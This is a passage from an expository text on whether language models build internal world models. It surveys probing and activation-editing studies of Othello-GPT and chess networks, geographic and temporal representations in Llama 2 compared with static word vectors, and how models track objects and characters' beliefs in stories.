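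Grammatical text therefore needs little knowledge of the world. Useful text needs more, because the writer has to choose words that fit the situation from those the grammar allows. This knowledge can be narrow, as in a network that can write only about children and their toys, but it has to cover the text's subject. A speaker without any could still describe the picnic picture in grammatical sentences, but someone who hadn't seen the picture would learn only that some people were doing something somewhere.

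## What models trained on board games represent

To check whether a network represents the world its text describes, researchers need to know the true state of that world at every point in the text. Nobody can write down the full state of the world behind a novel or a news report. Chess is easier because the list of moves determines where every piece stands, and the rules determine which moves may come next. Researchers can train a network only on lists of moves, treating the moves as text and the board as the world they describe. The network never receives the board, but a short program can compute it from the moves, so researchers can compare it with what the network represents.

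In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a network the size of the smallest GPT-2 in this way. They wrote each move as a starting square and an ending square, such as "f1b5", which let them test the network without a probe. They gave it the beginning of a new game and the first half of the next move, such as "f1", and looked at which square it predicted next. If a white bishop is on f1, the predicted square should be on one of the bishop's diagonals. Predicting g1 would suggest that the network has not tracked which piece is on f1, and predicting g2 would suggest that it has not tracked the pawn there.

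On positions 51 to 100 moves into a game, a network trained on 200,000 games predicted a legal square 97.7% of the time, and one trained on 15,000 games did so 74.0% of the time. The better network must have been using the position somehow, but its answers don't show whether it had anything like an internal representation of the board.

### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked inside a network of this kind. They chose Othello, which has simpler rules than chess but far too many possible games to memorise. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one unbroken line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and every trapped disc then changes colour. A player who can't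 do this has to pass, and when neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

In Othello, one move can change the colour of discs on the far side of the board, and a disc may change colour many times. The list of moves shows directly which squares are occupied, but you have to replay the game to find out who holds them.

The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and 25 million parameters. Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Nothing in the data indicated that the squares form a grid, that there are two colours or that discs flip.

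The trained network's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that open at C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the copy's error rate on games it had never seen was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, were wrong about at least 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% for linear probes on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, had an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the untrained network.

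To test whether Othello-GPT used this information, Li and colleagues edited its activations. To change a white disc on E6 to black, for example, they adjusted them in small steps until the probe's output for E6 changed to black and its output for the other squares stayed the same. They had to repeat the edit in several successive layers, because later layers otherwise partly restored the original colour from information the edit hadn't reached.

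If the edited board allowed, say, eight legal moves, the researchers took the network's eight most probable moves and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 test positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it, both scored against the edited board. In another 1,000 tests, the edited board was one that no legal game can reach. The edit worked at least as well there, reducing the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

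The impossible boards are the most impressive part of the experiment. No training game contained these positions, so the network can't have memorised which moves follow from them. The part of the network that chooses moves must be using the represented board.

### Whose board was it?

The definition of a world model that three of these researchers published in 2025 requires the map from activations to world to be simple, and it was doubtful whether the nonlinear probe was simple enough. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes an extreme case in which a very powerful network, used as a "probe", extracts the list of moves from the activations and works out the board from scratch. The world model would then be in the probe. The poor results on an untrained network and the success of the edits are both evidence against this, but Nanda was still wary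 of such powerful methods because they can easily push a network far from its normal way of working.

While examining individual neurons, Nanda noticed some that were active on every other move. One seemed to detect a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd moves, and the opposite colours on even moves. This makes sense if the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than its colour. Othello-GPT can use this representation to predict both players' moves because the same rules apply to both.

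This also explains why the linear probes failed. Let *t* be 1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. Let *m* be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". The disc is black when *t* × *m* = 1 and white when *t* × *m* = −1. Even if a linear probe can read both numbers, it needs a weighted sum *at* + *bm* + *k* that is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two ways for a disc to be black require

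*a* + *b* + *k* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *k* > 0,

which add up to *k* > 0. The two ways for it to be white require

*a* − *b* + *k* < 0 and −*a* + *b* + *k* < 0,

which add up to *k* < 0. No weights can satisfy all four conditions. A nonlinear probe can do it by combining the two facts, and Nanda guesses that the original probe had learned to do just that.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested the idea systematically. Linear probes for black, white and empty were right about 75% of the time at best. When the researchers relabelled the squares as mine, yours and empty, linear probes reached 99.6%. The new labels also made editing simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, the researchers added a fixed list of numbers, the "mine" direction for that square, to the activations in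 each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the older method. Erasing a disc left an average of 0.02 errors.

The worry about the probe was therefore partly right, since the probe did compute the last small step from "mine" to "black", but only that step. Chris Olah, a researcher who studies the internal workings of networks, had predicted this, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of both papers, had expected the representation to be truly nonlinear.

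With the new labels, the model's representation of who owns each disc meets the 2025 definition well. A linear map recovers ownership from the activations, no equally simple map recovers it from the list of moves, and the model's output changes when researchers edit the representation. A representation of which squares are empty wouldn't count as learned, because that information can be read directly from the moves.

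The episode also shows that negative results can mislead. For a few months, the best evidence suggested that the network had no simple representation of the board, because researchers had described the board in the way that seemed natural to them. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". A probe may fail to find a fact because the network lacks it, or because the network represents a slightly different fact that would serve just as well.

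### Estimating how good the players are

Random Othello moves are unlike anything people write. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained networks with 25 and 50 million parameters on 16 million chess games that people had played online. The networks read ordinary chess notation one character at a time, so they had to learn what counts as a move. The larger one made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. All 100 sampled games differed from every game in the training data by the tenth turn, so the network wasn't repeating stored games.

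Linear probes on the larger network correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, choosing among the twelve kinds of piece and "empty". Probes on an untrained network identified 74.7%. Karvonen then found a piece that the network was about to move and deleted it from the activations without changing the text of the game. Of the moves the network made next, 92% were legal on the altered board, compared with about 41% without the edit. However, deleting one pawn also blurred the network's representation of the others.

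A chess board may be easier to track than an Othello board, because pieces don't change colour and, as Nanda points out, a network can often find a piece by looking up where it last moved. Karvonen's more novel result is that a probe trained on a chess network could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 on the usual chess scale, although the game text never mentioned ratings. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. Strong and weak players choose different moves, so a network that can tell them apart will predict moves better.

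This estimate affected play. Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a "skill" direction. Subtracting a skill direction cut the larger network's win rate against Stockfish from about 70% to 12%, while adding one raised it only slightly, to 72%. But when each game began with 20 random moves, adding a skill direction raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. The network could play better chess than it did after these openings, but its task was to continue the game it was given. Karvonen's explanation is that a random opening looks like the work of poor players, so the network predicts more poor moves.

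Ilya Sutskever argued that predicting text requires capturing something about the people who wrote it. The network's estimate of player skill is a small example. The sentiment neuron is a similar one, but the text in that case contained words of praise and complaint, whereas this network had to infer skill from the quality of the moves.

### A procedure or a bag of rules

A programmer would compute an Othello board by starting with the four central discs and updating the board after each move. Othello-GPT can't do this, because a transformer processes all the moves at once. When it computes the board after move 40, it doesn't have a finished board from move 39 to update.

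Nanda and colleagues found preliminary evidence that the network doesn't always compute the board first and then the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete correct board, and this happened more often as the game went on. As the board fills up, a larger share of the empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler method might be enough. But the network still used its representation of the board late in the game. Editing that representation changed late moves as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the edit.

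In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) tried to work out how the network computes the board and then the moves. They found many separate rules, each dealing with a small part of the board. For example, if a player has just placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule makes the network more likely to mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is often right but goes wrong if one of those discs belonged to the other player. The network then takes longer to reach the right answer, as other rules in later layers outweigh the mistake.

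The model also seems to use local rules to choose moves. A move can be made legal by any of 1,036 patterns of discs, such as an empty G1 next to a line of the opponent's discs with one of the player's own at the end. Lin and colleagues found neurons that detected small groups of these patterns almost perfectly, and neurons in three layers covered about three quarters of all patterns. Other neurons, which the researchers call clock neurons, responded mainly to how many moves had passed. The move count helps with prediction because corners can't be reached in the first few moves but are often legal near the end.

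Lin and colleagues' best guess is that the network has only a bag of independent heuristics, though they couldn't rule out that it also contains a single compact procedure. They suggest that having only heuristics could explain the network's rare mistakes, which a correct program of a few lines would never make.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, measured how much of the network can be explained by rules about the board. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how active the neuron would be. In layer 5, trees of at most four questions explained over 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced neurons like these with the trees fitted to them, but its performance fell sharply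 when they removed the neurons.

Singh and colleagues also tested single rules. Suppose H3 is a legal move because of a line of discs along a diagonal. Switching off the neurons whose rules describe that diagonal should lower the probability of H3 more than it would if H3 were legal because of another line. On average, the probability of the move fell by 0.057 in the first case and 0.031 in the second, a modest effect. Even in the first case, the probability fell below a tenth of its original value only 29% of the time, so something besides those neurons must often support the same move. They also cite work by Maar, who found circuits that pass changes of ownership from move to move and don't fit an account based on local rules.

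Othello-GPT has a board representation and uses it, and the heuristics are an account of how the network fills in that board and what it does with it afterwards. They are therefore compatible with the world model, though people sometimes present them as a refutation of it. If this account is right, Othello-GPT represents the state of its world without having the rules of that world in their general form. Othello's rule for flipping discs is the same everywhere on the board. A person who knows it could play on a ten-by-ten board straight away, whereas a network that learned it separately for each group of squares would have to learn the new squares one by one.

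Even this conclusion may be too strong. A commenter on the post pointed out that a computer running an ordinary program for checking legal moves also carries out a long series of local checks. If a machine made all those checks at once, the program would look like a collection of unrelated rules. On this view, it is better to ask whether a short description generates the whole list. Nobody has answered that question for Othello-GPT, though a list with many rules that are wrong in particular situations would be hard to describe briefly.

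### Other networks and other rules

The results described so far come from a few small networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello games written as lists of squares. The models ranged from GPT-2 to Mistral and Qwen2.5, which have about 7 billion parameters. After training on more than 20 million synthetic games, all seven chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2%. Models that had already learned human language usually did no better than copies trained only on Othello, and often did worse.

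Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. After this alignment, the similarity between pairs of models ranged from about 69% to 97%. They take this as stronger evidence for a world model than probes provide, and as an answer to Bender and Koller's claim that a system trained only on form can't connect that form to anything else. Neither conclusion seems justified. The models they compared were trained on only 20,000 games. With synthetic games, models trained on that little data still chose illegal moves at least 24% of the time. Two networks can also resemble each other because both track which squares have appeared in the list of moves, without either representing who owns the discs. And a match between two networks trained only on moves doesn't connect either of them to a board.

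A language model has to cope with texts that follow different rules, such as a legal contract and a fairy tale. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, built a small version of this problem by training networks on two games at once. They combined ordinary Othello with one of three variants:

| Variant | What changes |
|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | Only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line change colour |
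| DelFlank | The game has a different starting position, players place discs next to their own, and trapped discs disappear |
| Iago | The rules stay the same, but a different token stands for each square |

The networks shared a representation of the board across games. The directions that edited the board in ordinary Othello worked nearly as well in NoMidFlip and DelFlank. For Iago, the network used nearly the same representation, but rotated. The directions for Iago and ordinary Othello had a similarity of only 0.03, which rose to 0.98 after a single rotation of the activations. Random directions treated in the same way reached 0.68.

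Sharing a board causes a problem when the moves so far could belong to either game but lead to different positions. An ideal predictor would average its predictions for the two games, weighted by how likely each game is. If both are equally likely, and one allows four moves and the other five, a move legal in both should get a probability of ½ × ¼ + ½ × ⅕ = 0.225, and a move legal only in the first should get 0.125. Chawla and colleagues found that the network handled such cases in Othello and NoMidFlip with a small circuit in its middle layers. The circuit produced a strong signal on squares that differed between the two games and almost none elsewhere. Of the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one of the games, 48% normally went to ordinary Othello. By intervening on the circuit, the researchers could raise this share to 68% or lower it to 1%.

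The result was different for DelFlank, whose random games soon stop looking like ordinary Othello. Out of 20 million, only about 19 would still be legal Othello after ten moves. On longer sequences that were legal in both games, the network represented the ordinary Othello board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%. Training had almost never rewarded it for representing both boards on such sequences, so it mainly represented the more useful one.

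Chawla and colleagues tested only pairs of games in equal proportions and one size of network. Their results still fit the theory of ideal prediction better than they fit the simplest reading of the Othello experiments, that the network just records the true board. What the network represents depends on which differences have mattered for predicting the next token.

### When the network breaks the rules

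Most of this research concerns board states. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) examined whether Othello-GPT follows the rules that connect one state to the next. They divided illegal moves into three classes: placing a disc on an occupied square, placing one on an empty square where it traps nothing, and making a move that would be legal only for the other player.

The total probability the network gave to illegal moves was low at first but grew during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. This is how often the network would make an illegal move at that point if it picked moves at random according to its probabilities. The 0.01% error rate that Li and colleagues reported is consistent with this, because it counts only the network's most probable move, over whole games. The rise fits Nanda and colleagues' earlier finding that the board representation becomes less accurate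 late in the game.

Linear probes could distinguish legal from illegal moves using the activations, and could also tell the three kinds of violation apart. Cao and colleagues then looked for a sign of illegal moves that didn't require labelled examples. They measured how far the activations moved from one turn to the next:

*d*ₜ = ‖*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁‖,

where *z*ₜ is the list of activations at move *t*. They compared each step with the usual length at that point in legal games, and then compared the four steps starting at a given move with the four before it. After an illegal move, the steps tended to become shorter.

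They scored this detector by how often it would rate a randomly chosen illegal move as more suspicious than a randomly chosen legal one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. This detector scored about 0.68. The score rose to about 0.75 when they first used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features. That was the best result from the eight types of autoencoder they tried.

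These scores are too low to detect illegal moves reliably, and they are weak evidence that the network represents the rules. Othello-GPT was trained only on legal games, so an illegal move might change the step length because the input is unfamiliar, even if the network represents no rules. Cao and colleagues didn't edit the activations to test whether the network uses the legality information their probes found.

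### How Othello differs from ordinary text

The Othello experiments show, against a general objection, that a network that only predicts the next token can form a representation of something it never receives as input and use it to make its predictions. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens in language models, because Othello is unusually favourable to world models.

A list of Othello moves is a complete and accurate record of a small, closed world, while ordinary text leaves out almost everything about the situation it describes. A report that a minister walked out of a meeting probably doesn't mention where she was sitting or what the weather was like, and it may be wrong about why she left. A reader or a network can't recover one exact state from such a report, only a range of possibilities.

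Training on Othello also favors a world model more strongly than training on ordinary text does. Nearly every prediction in Othello depends on the board, whereas a network can predict much of ordinary text from grammar and style. Representing the board takes a lot of space. Nanda estimates that it uses roughly 128 of the 512 dimensions available in Othello-GPT's activations, two for each square. Othello-GPT has room for this because it learns only one game, but a language model has to divide its capacity among all the subjects people write about. Nanda therefore expects language models to build explicit world models only where they improve prediction enough to justify the space.

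Finally, the edits are harder to check in language. If researchers edit a model's activations to flip a disc, the rules determine exactly which moves should now be legal. If they edit the activations to move a story's character from the kitchen to the garden, many continuations remain possible, and most of the next few words may be just as likely as before.

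## Maps, dates and described scenes inside language models

Some facts, such as where Lyon is and when Dante died, stay the same across millions of ordinary texts. Researchers can look these facts up and check whether a language model's activations contain them, much as they checked Othello-GPT's activations for the state of the board.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world. They studied Meta's Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the smaller Pythia models. They ran newspaper headlines and the names of places, people and works through each model and recorded the activations at the last token. They fitted a linear probe to these activations to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, and tested it on names not used to fit it. The table gives *R*², the share of the variation that the probe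 accounted for, on a scale where always guessing the average would score 0.

| What the probe predicted | Names | Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 2, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Location of places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Location of places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
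| Release date of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Date of *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Small neural network probes did little better than linear ones. Asking the model for a place's latitude and longitude before giving the name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the probes' scores.

A probe can score high even if the model contains no map. Suppose the model represents only which country each place is in. The probe could learn from its training examples where the middle of France is and put both Lyon and Marseille there. The arrangement of the countries would then be in the probe, not in the model.

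Gurnee and Tegmark raised this problem and tested for it by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training. They measured the share of places that the probe put closer to a target's true location than it put the target itself. For the largest model, this share rose from 7% to 16% when the target's country was left out, while guessing would give 50%. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a map, since the model might also sort places into larger regions that cross borders.

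Earlier studies had looked for similar structure in smaller domains. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared the representations of 18 common colour words with a colour space in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. In BERT and two similar models, words for colours that look alike tended to have similar representations, and the correspondence was statistically significant.

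In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) showed GPT-3 twenty small grids of zeros, each containing a single 1 and labelled with a word such as "left" or "top", and asked it to label a new grid. It was right 45% of the time, compared with 16% for guessing among the six words. Swapping the labels consistently, so that "left" meant right, made almost no difference (44%), but assigning them at random reduced the score to 16%. GPT-3 therefore seems to have used the relations between the words rather than memorised examples of labelled grids. It scored 28% on words missing from the examples. GPT-2 models did no better than guessing in most of these tests.

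### Geography in the newspapers

Some of this geography is easy to get from text without a neural network. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) took between 31,000 and 43,000 paragraphs from each of three American newspapers and counted how often each word appeared in each paragraph. They then used latent semantic analysis to compress these counts into 300 numbers per word. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers, even if they never appear in the same paragraph.

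Louwerse and Zwaan then calculated how similar the numbers were for every pair of 50 large American cities, and arranged the cities on a flat surface so that cities with similar numbers were close together. With text from the *Wall Street Journal*, positions along one axis correlated with longitude at 0.61, and positions along the other correlated with latitude at 0.32. The map was rough, but it came from articles that mostly weren't about geography. This was possible because "cities that are located together are debated together."

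*Spatial representations without spatial computations* (Gatti et al., 2022) points out that such data gave only relative positions. The map would fit the data equally well with north and south reversed, as would the octopus's map of the island. A probe avoids this problem because its training examples come with true coordinates.

These results suggest an objection to Gurnee and Tegmark's conclusion. If word counts contain a rough map, the geography a probe finds in a language model may already have been in the training text, and the network may have done little to work it out. Gurnee and Tegmark knew about the earlier studies but considered them limited, because those studies covered at most a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. Their own list of places was much longer, but they didn't test word counts on it.

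### What random labels can rule out

The standard check on probes, a control task with random labels, deals with a different problem: probes that memorise the answer for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then trained the same kind of probe to predict a random tag for each word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

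selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The network's high accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo, because the network could learn almost any set of tags. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still recommends measuring selectivity.

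*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. Control tasks still show how much a probe can memorise, but they matter less for Gurnee and Tegmark's results, because memorising the coordinates of some places doesn't directly help a probe locate others.

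Abdou and colleagues' results show why selectivity doesn't answer the objection about word counts. They randomly swapped the colour codes as a control, and their linear maps reached selectivities of up to 0.78, so memorisation wasn't the explanation. But representations made from simple word counts reached 0.70 to 0.72 in the same test, so most of the structure the probe found could have come from text statistics.

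### Running the same test on word counts

To see how much a language model adds, we have to give the same probe a simpler representation of the same names. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, did this with Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures. He used static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers calculated from which words appear near each other in a large body of text. He represented each name by averaging the vectors of its words, without passing the result through a network.

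Averaging works poorly for names like "Springfield", which many places share. Barenholtz therefore also used vectors that each correspond to one Wikipedia article. The table compares the methods on the names that have such a vector.

| Representation | *R*² for latitude / longitude | Median error for places | *R*² for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of static word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
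| Static vector for the Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

The vectors for places further east tend to be closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while those for places further west tend to be closer to the vectors for American universities' names. Together, these similarities provide a good deal of information about a place's longitude, even though none of the words specifies one.

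The comparison isn't entirely fair to the language models, because the article vectors already distinguish one Springfield from another and come from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the place names. But the vectors show that fixed associations can produce much of the same probing result.

They also show that coarse information can produce a high *R*². Guessing the average position of each place's country would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Knowing only the century in which someone died would score almost exactly 1 for the year. Within countries, Llama's predictions correlated only weakly with true latitude (0.35) and longitude (0.23). Barenholtz concludes that successful decoding can't by itself distinguish a representation of the world from word associations.

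However, he also found that Llama contains some geographic detail within countries that simple averages of static word vectors don't account for. He removed everything from its activations that a linear map could predict from a place's country, then trained a new probe on what was left. Within countries, the new probe's predictions had correlations of 0.55 with latitude and 0.53 with longitude. These fell to 0.46 and 0.39 when he also removed what the word vectors could predict. The original probe probably missed much of this detail because getting the country right did far more to reduce its overall error.

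Barenholtz also left whole continents out of the probe's training. Every representation he tested then did worse than guessing the average position. Gurnee and Tegmark had more success with missing countries, perhaps because neighbouring countries were still in the training data. Neither result suggests that a probe trained on only part of the world can recover a map of the whole world from these models.

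### Why months form a circle

A language model's representations of the twelve months often form a circle in calendar order when researchers plot them. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show mathematically how such shapes can arise from word counts.

They start with a score for how much more often two words appear near each other than chance would predict:

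*M*ᵢⱼ ≈ log(*P*ᵢⱼ / (*P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ))

Here *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability of finding words *i* and *j* near each other, and *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ are their individual probabilities. Static word vectors roughly reproduce these scores as dot products, which we get by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results.

Suppose each of the four seasons scores 1 with itself, 0 with the seasons next to it and −1 with the opposite season. We can reproduce these scores as dot products by putting spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). For example, the dot product of spring and summer is 0, and that of spring and autumn is −1. The four points lie on a circle, although we used only the scores to place them and not the fact that the year is a cycle.

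The score depends only on how far apart the seasons are. Karkada and colleagues found that this is roughly true of months in real text, and proved that when it holds, the main coordinates of month *t* are proportional to cos(2π*t*/12) and sin(2π*t*/12). The remaining coordinates are smaller and oscillate faster. Years don't repeat, so they form an open curve. For American states, the theory predicts patterns that vary slowly across the map. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in static word vectors and in larger language models.

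When researchers deleted all information about how often months appear near each other, the vectors for the months still formed a circle in the correct order. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. The use of many words depends on the time of year, so counting how often they appear near each month is enough to recover the order of the months.

This explains how part of a world model can arise more than it casts doubt on whether the model exists. The counts have a circular pattern because people do different things at different times of year, and compressing the counts recovers that yearly cycle. We should expect something like this if text reflects the world that produced it, as Ilya Sutskever argues. But finding a circle or a map in a language model isn't evidence of sophisticated processing, since static word vectors contain them too.

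Context can add to what the counts provide. "May" is also a verb, and when the rest of a prompt made clear that it meant the month, a language model's representations of the months became more circular in later layers.

### Changing a date

Researchers have to change a model's representation of a date to find out whether the model uses it. In the smallest Llama 2 model, Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron whose activity had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts that named a work and its creator and ended with "was written in 19". When they fixed the neuron's activity at different values, the model predicted different decades for each of the three works they tested (a song, a film and a book).

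They also set single neurons to zero and looked for the predictions that worsened most. Without one location neuron, the model gave a much lower probability to "Europe" in a phrase calling Mount Etna one of the continent's tallest active volcanoes. The date neuron's role was less clear. Of the ten predictions that worsened most without it, only two were parts of a year, and most of the others were parts of titles. It may help the model match albums or songs to a period, but it doesn't seem to represent only dates.

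Gurnee and Tegmark didn't test the map itself in this way. They could have moved a city to new coordinates in the activations and checked whether the model's answers about its neighbours and climate changed to match.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses an intervention on a model's representation of a place. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues found a pattern of activity in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responded specifically to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified this pattern to ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. This is good evidence that the representation affects the output, but it doesn't show whether the model represents where the bridge is.

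### Following a key through a story

Word counts are a less convincing explanation for facts that hold only in one story. Consider this one:

"Anna puts the key in the bag and the coin in the box. Then she empties the bag into the drawer."

The key ends up in the drawer, although the second sentence doesn't mention it. If we swap "key" and "coin", the key ends up in the box instead. Both versions contain the same words, so the average of their static word vectors is the same and can't show where the key is. A probe that could tell the two versions apart would have to use something the model had computed from word order.

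To test this, researchers could record a language model's activations after the last sentence of many such stories, then train a linear probe to predict from them which container holds the key.

Researchers could go further by finding the activations that carry the key's location in the swapped version and copying them into the original. If the model then continued "Anna goes to get the key from the" with "box" instead of "drawer", this would show that its output depends on the copied representation. The model should still place the coin in the box. Neither version puts both objects in the box, so the model couldn't give both answers by copying from either version.

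In 2021, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas did a similar experiment with two language models, BART and T5. The texts included instructions for pouring and draining beakers of coloured liquid. The researchers could read facts about the beakers from the models' activations using linear probes. They then combined the activations from two texts in which different beakers had been emptied. The models tended to continue with instructions that made sense if both beakers were empty.

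Li and colleagues point out that the probes did significantly better than chance but were far from perfectly accurate. They consider this reasonable evidence that the models had learned more than memorised statistics, though the models could still have been using heuristics. The models had also received extra training on these kinds of text, so the experiment doesn't show that they tracked scenes in general.

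In 2023, Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster tested a wider range of models. They described the contents of several boxes and a series of moves between them, then asked what each box contained. Of the models they tried without extra training, only those in the GPT-3.5 family, which had learned from large amounts of computer code as well as ordinary text, answered reliably enough to count as tracking the objects. T5 could learn to do it with extra training. Kim and Schuster concluded that training on text alone hadn't brought out the ability in these models. They studied only the answers, so their results don't show how GPT-3.5 represented the boxes.

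In *LLMs have "mental" models*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) also drew conclusions about internal models from answers alone. They gave language models drawings of pulley systems and asked which would multiply a person's force more. When one drawing showed a working system and the other showed disconnected parts, the models chose the working one 84% of the time on average. But the models' explanations treated both systems as connected. The models might have represented the working system without being able to explain their choice, or relied on a visual shortcut.

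### How a model keeps track

Like Othello-GPT, a language model can't simply update its picture of the scene after each step. In 2025, Belinda Li, Zifan Carl Guo and Jacob Andreas studied how language models work out the order of a set of objects after a series of swaps, and found two methods. In one, the model combines neighbouring swaps, then combines the results, and so on, so four swaps take two rounds and eight take three. In the other, it first rules out some orders with a shortcut related to whether the number of swaps is odd or even, then combines swaps to find the right one. The models tracked a changing state, but they didn't go through the changes one by one as a person might.

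To follow a story, a reader must also track what characters believe. If Tom leaves the room before Anna empties the bag, he will expect to find the key in the bag, although it is in the drawer. A model that represents only the real location will predict the wrong place for Tom to look.

Also in 2025, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues studied how a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters answers questions about what characters in a story believe. In their stories, two characters each fill a container and may not see what the other one does. The researchers swapped activations between stories and found that the model marked characters, containers and contents by their order of appearance, and stored the markers for each combination together. When a question named a character and a container, the model used the markers to find the matching contents earlier in the text. If the story said that one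 character could see the other, an additional marker let the model include what that character had seen.

The model therefore stores enough information to look up what each character believes when a question requires it, but it doesn't seem to keep a complete record of those beliefs. Changing the stored markers changes its answers in the expected way, so the model still represents beliefs.

Feelings are easier to guess from vocabulary than beliefs about where things are. Barenholtz averaged static word vectors over stories that conveyed one of twelve emotions without naming it, and matched 41% to 51% of the stories to the right emotion, against about 8% by chance. A probe that detects a character's grief in a language model may therefore be detecting little more than the words people use in sad stories.

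### Which representations are learned and causal

Whether the map of the world counts as learned depends on what we treat as the raw data. A language model given only the word "Lyon" receives no word counts, so the location must come from what the network learned in training. But Li and colleagues worry that the training text already contains a simple map, and say more work is needed before anyone can call Gurnee and Tegmark's maps learned. Barenholtz's comparison is part of that work, and suggests that word associations account for much of the map, while the language model adds precision. The case for learning is much stronger for scenes, because the same words in a different order can describe different outcomes.

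| Representation | Learned? | Causal? |
|---|---|---|
| Places in Llama 2 | Partly: better than static vectors, especially in precision | Switching off location neurons affects predictions, but nobody in these studies edited coordinates |
| Dates in Llama 2 | Partly: static vectors for articles score nearly as well | Some evidence, from one neuron and three works |
| Colours in BERT and similar models | Doubtful: word counts do almost as well | Not tested |
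| Circle of months | The shape alone isn't evidence, because static vectors have it too | Not tested by Karkada and colleagues |
| Contents of beakers in BART and T5 | Yes, in a narrow set of texts | Yes, in the same texts |
| Characters' beliefs in Llama 3 | Yes, in simple stories | Yes, in the same stories |

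## Whether the internal models are coherent

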